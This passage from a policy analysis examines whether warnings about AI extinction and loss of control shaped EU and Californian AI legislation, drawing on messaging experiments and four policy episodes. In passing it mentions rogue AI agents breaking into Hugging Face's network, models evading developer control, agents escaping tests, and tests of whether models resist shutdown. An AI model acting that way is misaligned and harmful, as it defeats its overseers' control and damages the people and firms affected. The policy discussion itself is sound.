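In *How “existential risk” became the AI industry’s most successful strategy*, Kayser-Bril (2026) of AlgorithmWatch, a group that monitors automated decision-making, compares AI companies with the tobacco industry. When scientists found in the 1950s that smoking was dangerous, cigarette executives kept asking for more research. Kayser-Bril argues that AI executives defend themselves more effectively by talking about possible future disasters, which makes documented problems such as discrimination and deepfakes look small, and by presenting themselves as the only people able to control such a powerful technology.

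His evidence is mostly about timing. In March 2023, while the AI Act was being negotiated, Elon Musk and other executives called for a moratorium on new language models, but none of them observed it. Commission documents from 2021 did not list societal collapse among the risks of AI, but in September 2023 the Commission's president, Ursula von der Leyen, repeated a public warning about extinction. Seconds later she praised the voluntary rules of American companies, and within months, he writes, she was pushing to weaken the Act.

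In 2023, a *Nature* editorial made the same complaint as the campaigners. A House of Lords committee called apocalyptic fears exaggerated and said they must not distract policymakers, though it accepted that catastrophe could not be ruled out. *How could the United Nations Global Digital Compact prevent cultural imposition*, which reports the committee's view, adds that the fear of extinction reflects the priorities of wealthy countries and can make people overlook suffering elsewhere.

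The record in Brussels only partly supports Kayser-Bril. FLI, which organised the moratorium letter, was lobbying for stricter rules on these same companies, and the Act's duties on systemic risk placed extra burdens on the largest developers. The critics have a better case about the Code of Practice, which kept loss of control, but not discrimination, on its compulsory list. But Google and Microsoft had asked for that change directly, and it is unclear whether talk of extinction helped them get it.

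*Examining Popular Arguments Against AI Existential Risk* (2025) analyzes the claim that talk of extinction distracts from present harms by increasing hype and investment. Critics who make this claim have to show that hype and investment increased, that the talk caused the increase, and that the increase took attention away from present harms. The second step is weak, because the success of ChatGPT is a simpler explanation for both the investment and the worry. The paper concedes, however, that technology executives could well distract from present harms by resisting regulation while recommending self-regulation.

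Leach (2026), in *A Thematic Analysis of the 2023-2024 Oversight of AI Hearings*, found that participants in a series of US Senate hearings came overwhelmingly from the technology industry. They used stories about AI's past, present and future to argue for particular rules, and dismissed alternatives as infeasible or even anti-American. This supports the complaint about corporate influence, but the stories covered much more than extinction.

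The usual reply to the critics is that legislators can worry about both short-term and long-term risks. *Big Bang, Low Bar* (2023), by a former academic director of Cambridge's Centre for the Study of Existential Risk, asks why anyone should have to choose, and complains that *Nature* ignored the connections between the two. *Current and Near-Term AI as a Potential Existential Risk Factor* (2022) argues that AI's present harms can make other existential risks worse. For instance, a society flooded with disinformation would probably handle a pandemic badly.

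The two concerns can also lead to the same rules, as when FLI and digital rights groups jointly asked for duties on the developers of general-purpose AI. Broad duties such as testing and documentation serve both concerns, but specific ones do so less well. For example, testing whether a model resists being shut down does not help a job applicant whom an algorithm has wrongly rejected. The AI Office also has a small staff and must decide which tests to run first.

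### Do headlines about extinction distract readers?

Two political scientists at the University of Zurich tested the claim on 10,800 people. Hoes and Gilardi (2025), in *Existential risk narratives about AI do not distract from its immediate harms*, describe three online experiments from 2024:

- Study 1, in February, had 3,000 American participants.
- Study 2, in May, had 1,500 Americans and 1,500 Britons.
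- Study 3, in June, had 4,800 Americans.

The researchers randomly divided the participants into groups. One group read five headlines, each with a short introductory text, about AI as a threat to humanity's existence. Another read about AI's immediate risks, a third read about its benefits, and a control group read no headlines. The researchers had ChatGPT rewrite real headlines in the style of the *New York Times* so that only the topic would differ.

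Participants then rated how capable AI is of causing various outcomes, how likely those outcomes are within ten years, and how great their impact would be. The table shows how the existential headlines changed these ratings. An asterisk marks changes that remained statistically significant after the researchers corrected for testing many hypotheses.

| What participants rated | Study 1 | Study 2 | Study 3 |
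| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Capability of causing existential risks (scale of 1 to 5) | +0.28* | – | +0.25* |
| Capability of causing immediate harms (1 to 5) | +0.18* | – | +0.12 |
| Likelihood of immediate harms (1 to 10) | – | +0.36 | +0.07 |
| Impact of immediate harms (1 to 10) | – | −0.42 | +0.11 |

The headlines made people somewhat more worried about existential risks. Five of the six figures in the other three rows are increases, whereas distraction should have produced decreases. In Study 1, people who had read about extinction thought AI more capable of causing immediate harm.

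The exception is the fall of 0.42 in Study 2, which narrowly missed significance after the correction (p = 0.051, against the usual threshold of 0.05). Study 3 did not reproduce it. The published figures imply that the true effect in Study 3 was probably between a fall of 0.2 and a rise of 0.4, so a fall as large as Study 2's is unlikely among Americans. But half the participants in Study 2 were British, and Study 3 had no British participants, so the experiments don't rule out a modest distraction effect in Britain. None of the experiments included anyone from an EU country.

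Hoes and Gilardi find no consistent evidence that reading about AI's existential risks distracts people from its immediate harms. In Study 3, participants thought AI was more capable of causing immediate harms than existential ones, and that the immediate harms were more likely, regardless of what they had read.

This is good evidence against the simplest version of the claim, that a person who reads about extinction stops caring about bias or job losses, but it is weaker evidence about politics. Reading five headlines in one sitting is much less exposure than years of news coverage. Survey respondents can also rate every risk as very worrying, whereas a parliamentary committee has limited time, and an afternoon spent on one problem can't be spent on another.

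*Anthropomorphism in the age of Large Language Models* (2026) interprets the experiments similarly. It contrasts them with work by Domínguez Hernández and colleagues, who argue that influential governance agendas can obscure documented harms. It considers the effects on funding, expertise and regulators' attention an open question.

### Emails to 7,300 legislative offices

The best-known experiment on legislators and AI took place in the United States in late 2021, a year before ChatGPT's release. For *Narratives and Expert Information in Agenda-setting*, Schiff and Schiff (2023) worked with an AI think tank to email more than 7,300 state legislative offices, and randomly assigned each office one of six versions of the email.

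The versions combined three kinds of content with two framings. Some offices received a story, others expert information with a fact sheet, and the control group only background on the think tank and a link to its website. The framing emphasized either economic and geopolitical competition or ethics and social effects. Schiff and Schiff (2024), in *In shaping AI policy, stories about social impacts are just as important*, give two examples of the stories, one about the rivalry between the United States and China and one about Robert Williams, whom police wrongly arrested because of facial recognition.

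All the emails invited legislators to a webinar that December. The researchers counted an office as engaged if someone clicked on the material, registered for the webinar, or attended it.

Compared with the control email, expert information increased engagement by 28% and stories increased it by 34%, and the researchers consider the two equally effective. The ethical frame worked as well as the economic one, regardless of party. Engagement increased more in legislatures with more staff and longer sessions, and in states with less experience of AI policy.

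The percentages are relative, so if 100 of every 1,000 offices had responded to the control email, about 134 would have responded to a story. Part of the difference may come from the links, since a story about a wrongful arrest is more tempting to open than a think tank's website.

For campaigners in Brussels, the experiment suggests that legislators will look at material on AI's social harms even when much of the debate is about competitiveness. It doesn't show how they would respond to material on extinction, which is so far from everyday politics that it might attract more clicks because it is startling, or fewer because it sounds like science fiction.

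### Later tests of the extinction message

No published experiment appears to have tested messages about extinction or loss of control on legislators anywhere, or on the public in any EU country. Schiff's *How new issues become polarized*, the nearest later work on American state legislators, combines a survey of 129 of them with case studies of how AI becomes a partisan issue, but it does not vary the message.

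Most of the newer tests measure which messages would move the public to act, and messages about extinction do badly in them. In *From Catastrophic to Concrete*, Trippenbach, Scala and colleagues (2025) showed 1,063 Americans 18 short messages on six themes. In each of 15 questions, respondents chose the most and least compelling of four messages. Jobs ranked first, children also did well, and existential risk came last. Even among 18- to 24-year-olds, the age group that rated it highest, existential risk ranked only fourth.

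The method forces people to rank the messages, so one has to come last even if they all work. The test had no control group, so it cannot show whether the extinction message would move people more than seeing no message. Two of the researchers work at the Seismic Foundation, which wants to mobilise the public on AI. They accept that the extinction risk is real, but recommend talking about jobs and children because they think this will create demand for rules on AI generally.

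Social Change Lab, a British organisation that studies social movements, ran a randomised trial with 3,467 British adults in March 2026. According to *Extinction risk is not the right first sentence*, a forum post by a technology entrepreneur, participants read about one or more of AI's harms and the researchers then measured their willingness to act. On the resulting index, environmental harm scored 100, job loss 58 and human extinction 14, the lowest score. These appear to be relative scores, not percentages of people who would act. More than a quarter of all participants signed a real petition for AI regulation.

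The post is a source to use with some caution. It also claims, citing Seismic, that concern about loss of control fell from 67% to 36% in two years, but Trippenbach and colleagues describe such concern as steady at around 60%.

In less rigorous tests in July and August 2026, the consultancy Engagious played messages to groups of American conservatives and liberals and recorded their reactions from moment to moment. The most persuasive sequence in its *Topline AI-related findings from conservative and liberal dial tests* (2026) started with present problems such as jobs and harm to children, moved on to the Hugging Face breach and ended with catastrophe. This fits the idea that the concerns reinforce one another, but focus groups are small and participants were not randomly assigned to messages.

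*Views on AI Existential Risk Before and After a Public Event* (2026) surveyed 89 people at a Harvard event about a book arguing that superhuman AI would kill everyone. Their median estimate of the risk afterwards was 70%, but they had chosen to attend and were not typical voters.

Legislators and the public may find different arguments persuasive. The same forum post reports that ControlAI, a campaign group with a team of three, used the extinction argument to get more than 100 British parliamentarians to publicly back AI safety measures. But nobody approached a comparable group of parliamentarians with a different argument, so we can't tell how much the argument mattered compared with persistence or good contacts.

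### From answers and clicks to legislation

Public concern can grow a great deal without changing which problems a legislature actively works on, because voters may care more about other things. Trippenbach and colleagues draw on a June 2025 survey of about 2,000 people in each of five countries, including France, Germany and Poland. Respondents considered AI a less important problem than war, climate change, mental health or unemployment.

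A politician can ignore a popular policy with little consequence. In the AI Policy Institute's *The AI Safety Majority* (2026), a poll of 1,007 likely American voters, respondents preferred mandatory safety standards to every alternative offered. But a forced choice between policies does not measure how many people would change their vote based on which policy is adopted.

It is also uncertain how much public opinion has shaped AI policy. In *Setting the Agenda for AI*, a dissertation on American policy, Schiff (2022) found that experts mostly drove the emerging agenda and that the public did not appear to play a key role in directing attention to ethical issues. If the same is true in the EU, the Zurich experiments matter less than both sides might hope. Extinction headlines could change a few officials' priorities without changing the public's.

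Clicks come from the relevant people, but clicking a link takes only a second, and an aide or an opponent of regulation may have done it. To take up an issue, a legislator has to give it staff time and political capital that other issues also need. *Good ideas aren't enough in AI policy*, another forum post, describes lawmakers checking a proposal with their backers and with interest groups, and working out which coalitions they would lose by supporting it, before they commit. In the EU, even an enthusiastic MEP also needs the support of the Commission and the Council.

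*How Responsive Are Legislators to Policy Information* (Zelizer, 2018) tested whether policy research affects legislators' support for pending proposals. Zelizer prepared briefings on 16 real bills in a southern US state and met about 75 legislators, briefing each on four bills chosen at random, as he explains in *Policymakers follow informed expertise* (Niskanen Center). He could then compare support for a bill between legislators who had heard the briefing and those who had not.

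Researchers could do the same with AI amendments in the European Parliament, describing an amendment to some MEPs as protection against loss of control and to others as protection against faulty products. This would show which argument wins votes far better than clicks do. But it wouldn't show what puts an issue on the agenda, because the amendments, like the bills in Zelizer's experiment, would already be there. To test that, researchers would need many comparable legislatures and a way to expose only some of them to the extinction argument, but the EU has only one Parliament, and its members talk to each other.

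## Four episodes in which legislatures took up or dropped AI risk

There is only one European Parliament to study, so we have to look at history to find out what puts AI risk on a legislature's agenda. For each of four episodes since 2023, we can ask how politicians framed AI, what else changed at the time, which issues entered or left the agenda, and what the final text contained.

Political scientists have long studied one possible trigger, the focusing event. John Kingdon made the term well known in *Agendas, Alternatives, and Public Policies* (1984). Thomas Birkland later defined it more strictly, as an event that is sudden and fairly rare, does harm or reveals the possibility of greater harm, affects a particular place or group, and becomes known to policymakers and the public at almost the same time. Oil spills and earthquakes are typical examples. Kingdon thought such events seldom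 lead to a law unless somebody also has a proposal ready and the political moment is favourable.

The Hugging Face breach of July 2026 fits Birkland's definition better than the release of ChatGPT or an open letter, because it did little damage but suggested that worse could follow. The release of ChatGPT was sudden, but it was a product launch, not a disaster. An open letter is an attempt to explain what an event means.

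### 2023: ChatGPT, two letters and a speech

FLI published its open letter *Pause Giant AI Experiments* on 22 March 2023. The signatories wanted developers to stop training systems more powerful than GPT-4 for at least six months, and governments to impose a moratorium if developers refused. They asked, "Should we risk loss of control of our civilization?" FLI had used no such language in its legal proposals to the Parliament the year before.

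The Center for AI Safety followed on 30 May with its one-sentence *Statement on AI Risk*, which called for treating the risk of extinction from AI as a global priority alongside pandemics and nuclear war. The heads of OpenAI, Google DeepMind and Anthropic signed it.

| Date | Event |
| --- | --- |
| 30 November 2022 | OpenAI releases ChatGPT |
| 6 December 2022 | The Council adopts its position, which postpones the details on general-purpose AI |
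| Mid-March 2023 | The two lead MEPs circulate draft duties for general-purpose AI; OpenAI releases GPT-4 |
| 22 March | FLI publishes the pause letter |
| 31 March | Italy's data protection authority announces an order that leads OpenAI to block ChatGPT there |
| 17 April | Twelve MEPs working on the AI Act reply to the pause letter |
| 11 May | The Parliament's committees approve duties for foundation models |
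| 30 May | The Center for AI Safety publishes the extinction statement |
| 14 June | The full Parliament adopts its position |
| 13 September | Ursula von der Leyen quotes the extinction statement |

The extinction statement can't have caused the Parliament's duties for foundation models, because the committees had approved those duties 19 days earlier. The pause letter can't have started the work either, since the lead MEPs already had a draft. ChatGPT came before all of this, and as late as February Camille Schyns still expected the Parliament to postpone the matter. The MEPs probably changed their minds between then and the middle of March, when ChatGPT was everywhere in the news and neither the pause letter nor the extinction statement existed.

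The pause letter may still have influenced what happened next. In their reply of 17 April, the twelve MEPs rejected its more alarmist claims but agreed that powerful AI needed political attention. They promised rules specifically for foundation models and called for an international summit. Their reply is better evidence of influence than timing alone, because the people drafting the law named the letter themselves. But Italy's action against ChatGPT and heavy lobbying by the technology companies came in the same weeks.

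The Parliament's June text required providers of foundation models to reduce foreseeable risks to health, safety, fundamental rights, the environment, democracy and the rule of law. It did not list extinction, but it did require "corrigibility", a term AI safety researchers use to mean that a system lets people correct it or switch it off. Somebody familiar with the debate about loss of control had evidently reached the drafters. The term disappeared during negotiations with the Council.

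Von der Leyen gave her speech during those negotiations. She proposed a global panel on AI, modelled on the one that reviews climate science. Nothing in the final Act can be confidently traced to the speech.

The Act's wording on control has a clearer origin. Recital 110's phrase about control and alignment with human intent also appears in the Bletchley Declaration, which governments agreed at an AI safety summit in Britain on 1 November 2023. The recital's passages on self-replicating models and on a chain reaction affecting an entire city closely follow a code of conduct that the G7 countries published two days earlier. The EU took part in both the declaration and the code.

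The extinction statement may therefore have influenced the AI Act indirectly. Britain announced its summit eight days after the statement, the summit produced the declaration, and the EU's negotiators almost certainly copied from the declaration. It is much less certain that the statement prompted the summit, because Rishi Sunak, the British prime minister, had already met the heads of the three leading laboratories to discuss AI safety in May, before the statement came out. Even if the statement did influence the Act, the result was only a non-binding recital.

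### California's two bills

California offers the closest thing to a controlled comparison. State Senator Scott Wiener wrote two bills on frontier models, and the legislature passed both. Governor Gavin Newsom vetoed the first, SB 1047, on 29 September 2024 and signed the second, SB 53, on 29 September 2025.

| | SB 1047 | SB 53 |
| --- | --- | --- |
| Main target | Models trained with more than 10²⁶ operations, at a computing cost above $100 million | Models trained with more than 10²⁶ operations, with the heaviest duties for developers earning over $500 million a year |
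| Before training | Safety protocol, protection against theft and the ability to shut the model down fully | No separate duties |
| Dangerous models | No use or release if there is an unreasonable risk of critical harm | The developer must publish a safety framework and follow it |
| Outside audits | Every year from 2026 | None required |
| Reporting incidents | Within 72 hours | Within 15 days, or 24 hours if lives are in imminent danger |
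| Maximum fine | 10% of the computing cost of training, 30% for later violations | $1 million per violation |

SB 1047 would have applied before training began, whether or not the developer planned to sell the model, and it would have set a legal limit on "unreasonable" risk, though that term may be vague. The EU's rules do not clearly do either. SB 53 has neither the shutdown requirement nor the limit on risk. For a model that cost $100 million to train, the maximum fine for a first violation is $1 million under SB 53, compared with $10 million under SB 1047.

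SB 53 named loss of control more openly than SB 1047, though it demanded less. SB 1047 defined critical harm mainly through weapons, cyberattacks and crimes that a model might commit with little human oversight. SB 53's list of catastrophic risks includes a model "evading the control of its frontier developer or user", if this could contribute to more than 50 deaths or serious injuries, or more than $1 billion in damage. This explicit language evidently did not prevent SB 53 from becoming law.

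Newsom said he vetoed SB 1047 because a law aimed only at the largest models could create "a false sense of security", when smaller ones might be just as dangerous. He also objected that the bill ignored whether a model was used in a risky setting. Google and Microsoft had told European legislators much the same in 2022. But SB 53 uses the same threshold of 10²⁶ operations, and its requirements don't depend on the setting either, so these objections can hardly have been decisive. SB 53's lighter duties are a more convincing explanation for his change of mind.

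Circumstances also favoured SB 53. After vetoing SB 1047, Newsom asked a group of academics for advice. In June 2025 the group recommended transparency, incident reporting and whistleblower protection, all of which SB 53 contains. Many leading developers had meanwhile published safety frameworks, and the EU's Code of Practice required signatories to write one, so SB 53's requirement that large developers publish a framework added little to their costs. Anthropic, which had given SB 1047 only cautious support, endorsed SB 53. In July 2025 the US Senate voted 99 to 1 to remove a proposed moratorium on state AI laws from a budget bill, which left California free to act.

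No AI disaster happened between the two bills. The main changes were in the content of the proposal and the number of powerful opponents, so a focusing event is not always necessary.

### The EU simplification package

In 2025 the EU's political agenda turned to competitiveness. Mario Draghi, a former president of the European Central Bank, had warned in a report for the Commission in September 2024 that Europe was falling behind, partly because of burdensome regulation. In February 2025 the Commission announced that it would withdraw its proposed AI Liability Directive, which would have made it easier for people harmed by AI to win damages. In July more than 40 European companies, including Airbus, ASML and Mistral, asked for a two-year pause in the AI Act's rules on high-risk uses and general-purpose models.

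The Commission refused at first, and the duties for general-purpose models began to apply in August. But in November it proposed the Digital Omnibus, a package of changes to EU digital laws, and suggested postponing the duties for high-risk uses. It argued that the technical standards that companies needed for compliance were not ready.

The legislators agreed to the delay in the AI Omnibus of July 2026. According to the law firm Wilson Sonsini's WSGR Data Advisor, the main duties for uses such as hiring software will now apply from 2 December 2027, and those for AI built into certain regulated products from 2 August 2028. The original dates were August 2026 and August 2027. The Commission's powers over providers of general-purpose models took effect on schedule. The original Act already gave these providers until August 2027 to comply for models placed on the market before August 2025.

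The delay affected rules against harms that people already suffer, such as discrimination by a hiring algorithm. The frontier rules might have seemed a likelier first target for a campaign against burdensome rules, since they deal with more speculative dangers. Critics who say that talk of extinction distracts from present harms could regard the delay as confirmation.

However, there are simpler explanations than fear of loss of control, which may have played no part. The frontier rules on systemic risk already applied when the Commission made its proposal, and companies could use a Code of Practice to comply with them. The high-risk rules had not yet taken effect, and the standards for them were not ready. The high-risk rules also affect thousands of European firms, whereas the frontier rules affect a handful of mostly American ones, so a politician who wanted to help European business had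 little to gain from attacking the frontier rules.

The Commission's proposal kept the frontier rules almost eight months before the Hugging Face breach, so the breach cannot explain why they survived there. If anything, the timing was unlucky for people who wanted stricter rules, because the strongest evidence yet for their concerns appeared after legislators had finished amending the Act, when MEPs had no open bill to which they could attach a stricter rule. Hugging Face announced the break-in on 16 July, and the Omnibus entered into force on 27 July.

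### Autumn 2026: leaders, MEPs and advisers

#### How AI reached the leaders' agenda

EU heads of state and government met in Dublin on 13 November 2026 for their first summit discussion devoted to AI. These leaders form the European Council, which sets political priorities but does not pass laws. A separate body, the Council of ministers, negotiated the AI Act.

The summer's incidents may have had little to do with the decision to meet, though the breach is an obvious candidate for the cause. The Indian Express' *EU leaders seek to tackle challenges at first ever AI summit* mentions alarm over rogue agents as part of the background. The Irish presidency's official listing, *Informal meeting of EU Heads of State or Government*, had announced a meeting on that date about "topical issues and strategic priorities" without mentioning AI. In July, Semafor's *EU leaders to discuss AI later this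 year* reported that the leaders had decided to hold a meeting on AI. Citing Politico, it says they did so because they had come to see AI as a matter of "national security and geopolitical influence", and it mentions a push to depend less on Washington. The decision and the breach became public in the same month, so the dates alone do not show whether the breach prompted the meeting.

The invitation supports the competitiveness explanation. In it, António Costa, the president of the European Council, mentioned a March summit where leaders had called for investment in future technologies, according to Interfax-Ukraine's *Голова Євроради запросив європейських лідерів на неформальний саміт ЄС з питань ШІ*. He planned a first session with Arthur Mensch, the head of Mistral, on competitiveness and "AI sovereignty", and a second with Geoffrey Hinton, a Nobel laureate who has put the chance of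 AI causing human extinction at 10 to 20%. Costa listed fundamental rights, children, democracy, the European social model, market concentration and cybersecurity as topics for Hinton's session. The topics Interfax-Ukraine quoted did not include loss of control.

Costa wrote on X that the summit's purpose was to strengthen competitiveness and sovereignty and contribute to international cooperation, according to *EU leaders to meet in Dublin for AI summit next week* (The Brussels Times, 2026).

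AI soon had to share the leaders' attention with Ukraine. On 3 November, Costa's *Informal meeting of Heads of State or Government of 13 November 2026* (2026) announced AI as the only subject. By the day of the summit, the European Council's *Informal meeting of heads of state or government* (2026) gave the subject as "AI and support for Ukraine". American envoys had arrived in Dublin the day before, after talks in Moscow. On his way in, Latvia's prime minister, Andris Kulbergs, said there were much more important things than AI, referring to the question of who should represent the EU in peace talks.

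#### What the leaders discussed

Hinton ignored the narrower brief. LBC's *AI should be for benefit rather than ‘ruination’ of mankind* reports that he gave the leaders a "stark message" about AI's potential to destroy the world and asked Europe to start building global governance. Von der Leyen said afterwards that he had described "enormous risks", specifically "runaway AI". She added that the leaders had discussed how to control new frontier models, using the comparison of medicines, which companies must test intensively before people can use them. The Irish prime minister, Micheál Martin, concluded that safety had to begin at the design stage.

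The comparison with medicines implies stricter rules than those in the AI Act, because a drug company needs an authority's permission to sell a new drug. But von der Leyen did not propose such a requirement for AI. She defended the Act as a balance between innovation and control, and remarked that the EU now gets praise for a law that people once said would stifle innovation.

An EU official told Politico that the talks alternated between the existential threat and the economic benefits. Politico's article, available in Greek in Οικονομικός Ταχυδρόμος's *ΕΕ* (2026) and in Romanian in Antena 3's *Politico*, describes paralysis, distraction and defeatism in European capitals. It quotes a senior official admitting that "we won't pretend to be experts in AI" (translated back from Romanian). It also contrasts Europe with the United States, where election campaigns and money from groups on both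 sides of the issue have pushed politicians to take clearer positions.

Romania's president, Nicușor Dan, was more specific. He said somebody must be liable if several AI agents take decisions one after another, without a human checking each of them, and the chain ends in an accident. He asked how to regulate this without slowing Europe down in a fierce economic competition. Cotidianul's *Consiliul European informal de la Dublin*, which quotes him, describes the meeting in its headline as discussions without decisions. The directive that the Commission withdrew in 2025 covered AI liability, so the leaders were partly returning to a subject the EU had dropped in the name of competitiveness.

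The concrete figures von der Leyen gave after the summit were about industry. Report.az's *Costa* (2026) reports that she expected about €30 billion for AI factories and "gigafactories" (large computing centres) and estimated that technological sovereignty would take at least €500 billion in investment. By comparison, the Commission's proposal to strengthen the AI Office consisted of 38 posts.

A Microsoft outage that week also favoured the industrial frame. It disrupted EU institutions on the Thursday and Friday, and Politico treated it as fresh evidence of Europe's dependence on American technology. An outage at one's own office is easier to grasp than AI agents breaking into a company's network four months earlier.

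InfoCom's *Η ΕΕ βάζει στο τραπέζι τη χρηματοδότηση ευρωπαϊκών μοντέλων AI* (2026) describes the European Council's preparatory note, which covers dependence on foreign suppliers, investment, disinformation, discrimination, cyber risks to critical infrastructure, and jobs. The leaders also discussed international safeguards for advanced systems. Costa thought the EU could use its experience with the AI Act to help shape international standards through the G7, the G20 and the United Nations. The leaders will return to AI on 5 February 2027, and a social summit later that year will deal with its effects on work.

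In early December, The Brussels Times' *EU faces crossroads on enlargement, AI, and economy, Costa warns* reported a speech in which Costa discussed investment and supply chains, then democracy, privacy, security, employment and human dignity. The article does not mention runaway AI or give any sign that Hinton's warning changed Costa's priorities.

#### The Parliament's resolution

The day before the summit, the Parliament adopted a resolution on AI by 405 votes to 133, with 60 abstentions. According to The Brussels Times, it concerned the use of AI in EU democratic processes and public administration, not the summer's incidents. MEPs wanted to keep AI used in EU institutions under human oversight, give priority to European tools, and have the EU's Charter of Fundamental Rights protect people's identity and likeness. They also proposed an "AI observatory" to help parliamentary committees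 assess laws on AI, at no extra cost.

The demand closest to existential risk was for an international agreement on technologies with global consequences for security and society. MEPs wanted it modelled on nuclear non-proliferation, with the EU taking a leading role. The nuclear comparison resembles the one in the 2023 extinction statement. But the resolution was not binding, and the report of the vote does not mention any duty on developers to prevent loss of control. The 405 votes therefore show broad support for oversight of AI, but they do not show that a majority thought AI might escape human control.

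#### The advisers' statement

On 16 November, the Commission's Group of Chief Scientific Advisors and its European Group on Ethics, neither of which can legislate, gave the clearest response to the dangers of highly autonomous systems in a joint statement. The Commission called the joint statement an unusual step, according to DG Humana's *When advisers say AI must protect human agency* (2026).

The Ethics Advice Mechanism's *The next phase of artificial intelligence* argues that "traditional guard rails no longer suffice". It favours letting lower-risk applications advance more quickly, but calls for stronger testing, human oversight and safeguards for systems that are highly autonomous or whose deployment would be hard to reverse. It also calls on the EU to build the capacity to evaluate models independently of their developers, and to learn from failures and near misses.

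Several of these points match weaknesses in the current rules, such as the lack of a duty to report near misses. The advisers also oppose any weakening of existing legislation, a pointed request less than four months after the Omnibus postponed the high-risk duties. But their statement came three days after the summit, so it could not have influenced what the leaders said in Dublin.

### Frames, causes and missing evidence

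Politicians choose their frames partly because they expect them to work, so a correlation between a frame and an outcome cannot show that the frame caused the outcome. If Wiener concluded from the veto that only a transparency law could pass, the transparency frame was as much a result of the political situation as a cause of SB 53's success. The email experiment on American state legislators avoided this problem, but it did not measure votes.

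The four episodes are also a biased sample, because all are well known for something that happened or that people expected to happen. A fair test would include months when campaigners warned of extinction and legislators did nothing, and laws on dangerous technology that passed without such warnings. Four cases from two political systems are too few to separate the effects of company lobbying, an available proposal, a favourable moment and a frightening event.

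Documents could narrow the possibilities. For 2023, dated drafts of the Parliament's text that name the MEPs who proposed each change might show who introduced "corrigibility" and whether they did so before or after the pause letter. For 2026, minutes of the talks in which governments chose AI as the subject for Dublin could show whether anyone mentioned Hugging Face. Interviews would also help, though politicians have more reason to recall being moved by a Nobel laureate than getting a phone call from a company.

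## Proposals to go beyond the AI Act

At a conference in Dublin in October 2026, Henna Virkkunen repeatedly said that the AI Act was enough to deal with autonomous agents (Jahangir 2026, *Is Europe Ready for Advanced AI?*). Many people who fear a loss of control think she is wrong, but they disagree about the remedy. Some want the Commission to use all its existing powers. Others want new liability rules, an international body, or a ban on the most dangerous AI development. Other critics think Europe should regulate less and build more.

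### Full enforcement, with independent checks

The Future Society, Pour Demain and the French AI safety organisation CeSIA made the most modest proposal in an open letter to the European Council in November 2026. Two MEPs and the computer scientist Stuart Russell joined them. According to Uuk, they want the Commission to follow up its requests for information with the Act's full range of measures, including the Commission's own evaluations, fines and the removal of models from the market. They also want the EU to verify developers' claims about their computation and test results.

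A developer currently calculates for itself whether a model exceeds the threshold of 10²⁵ operations. An inspector could check its figure against the company's computing records. If 10,000 chips each perform 400 trillion useful operations a second for 30 days, the total is slightly more than 10²⁵. A developer that had declared half as much would have to show what else the chips were doing. Inspectors could also repeat a random sample of the company's safety tests. The Commission can already demand documents and access to models, so these checks would mainly require more staff rather than a new law.

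Full enforcement might also settle whether the Act covers accidents during testing. Commission spokesperson Thomas Regnier said the Act can be "enforced against any provider, starting from the testing phase" if a loss of control affects the EU's internal market, according to The New Indian Express (*EU vows AI rules will protect Europeans. Will they?*). His claim goes further than the case-by-case assessment the Commission had described to MLex, and only a court can confirm it.

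Enforcement could provoke American retaliation. When the Commission announced an €890 million fine for Google under the Digital Markets Act, Donald Trump accused the EU of "robbing" American companies and threatened "a very big price", as Soares reports. Supporters of enforcement think that backing down would be worse. Researchers and civil society groups wrote to the Commission in July that the credibility of the whole system depended on using penalties where appropriate. Chloé Touzet of SaferAI, one of the organisations behind the letter, expected the first three to six months of enforcement to set the tone for years.

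This is a good answer to threats over fines, but it doesn't help when the US government controls access to the model. The Commission can fine a company for refusing access, but granting it might break American law. The New Indian Express reports that the EU needed months to test Anthropic's Mythos after American export control orders, and that an EU official admitted this could happen again.

### Liability for damage

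In Soares (2026), *European Parliament Divided on How to Govern AI At Home and Abroad*, Brando Benifei says that fines under the Act do not compensate anyone and that victims struggle to prove fault and causation, especially when an AI system has made its own decisions.

The Commission proposed an AI Liability Directive in September 2022 to help people harmed by AI claim compensation. They must normally prove that the defendant was at fault and that this fault caused the damage, which is hard when the evidence is on the developer's servers. The directive would have let courts order companies to disclose evidence about high-risk systems and, in some cases, presume that the fault caused the damage unless the company showed otherwise.

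The directive's original text would not have helped much against a runaway general-purpose model, because its disclosure rule covered only high-risk systems. Agence Europe's *AI liability directive should be extended and include strict liability* reports that the Parliament's research service recommended in 2024 that the directive cover general-purpose AI too. Strict liability means that a company pays for damage even if it was not careless. Inside Privacy's *European Parliament study recommends strict liability regime for high-risk AI systems* describes another study for the Parliament, under whose proposal companies could not defend themselves by arguing that they had taken due care or that the system had acted autonomously. Such a rule would suit an agent that escapes from a test, but the study recommended it only for high-risk systems.

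In February 2025 the Commission announced that it would withdraw the AI liability directive because it saw no prospect of agreement. Bird & Bird's *Proposed EU AI liability rules withdrawn* reports that supporters in the Parliament instead blamed pressure from the technology industry. The Commission's explanation holds up fairly well, since Commissioner Jozef Síkela later said that national governments had been very reluctant, and MEPs were also divided. In May 2025 the Parliament's internal market committee rejected the proposal by 32 votes to 15, according to Agence Europe's *MEPs deem directive on AI liability “premature” and “superfluous”*. Digital Policy Alert's *European Parliament’s Legal Affairs Committee rejected proposal for legal action* (2025) reports that the legal affairs committee decided that December not to sue the Commission over the withdrawal.

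The incidents of 2026 revived the idea. In September Benifei, Axel Voss, Michael McNamara and Kim van Sparrentak, MEPs from four political groups, called for an AI Liability Act. Báo Mới's *EU đề xuất quy định trách nhiệm pháp lý với AI* reports that the act would make companies such as OpenAI and Anthropic liable even for damage nobody had foreseen. *Von der Leyen’s centrist allies clash over AI liability rules* (Stanciuc, 2026) reports that van Sparrentak, a Dutch Green, wants it to cover testing and development. That would close the gap for harm done by unreleased models. In a parliamentary debate on 22 October, she compared AI to an exploding phone charger, for which nobody would hesitate to hold the manufacturer liable.

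Arba Kokalari, a Swedish centre-right MEP who helped lead the Parliament's work on the AI Omnibus, replied that Europe already had a full rulebook in the AI Act, parts of which do not yet apply. She accused the Greens and Socialists of living on a different planet. Her side can also cite the EU's revised product liability rules, which cover software and apply from 9 December 2026. Voss, who belongs to the same political group as Kokalari, disagrees. He had argued that an AI liability directive could make things simpler for companies by replacing 27 national approaches, as Stieffatre reports in *Directive on AI liability still a long way from achieving unanimity*.

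The revised product liability rules leave a large gap. Only individuals can claim under them, which excludes companies like Hugging Face, and a manufacturer can generally defend itself by showing that it never placed the product on the market. Voss and his allies therefore have the better argument about what current law covers.

Liability also has supporters who dislike regulation. *Trump's AI liability push leaves rogue-agent blame unclear* (Stanciuc, 2026) reports that the White House wants to keep AI safe through lawsuits instead of new rules, but that experts doubt American law covers rogue agents.

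#### When the damage is more than a company can pay

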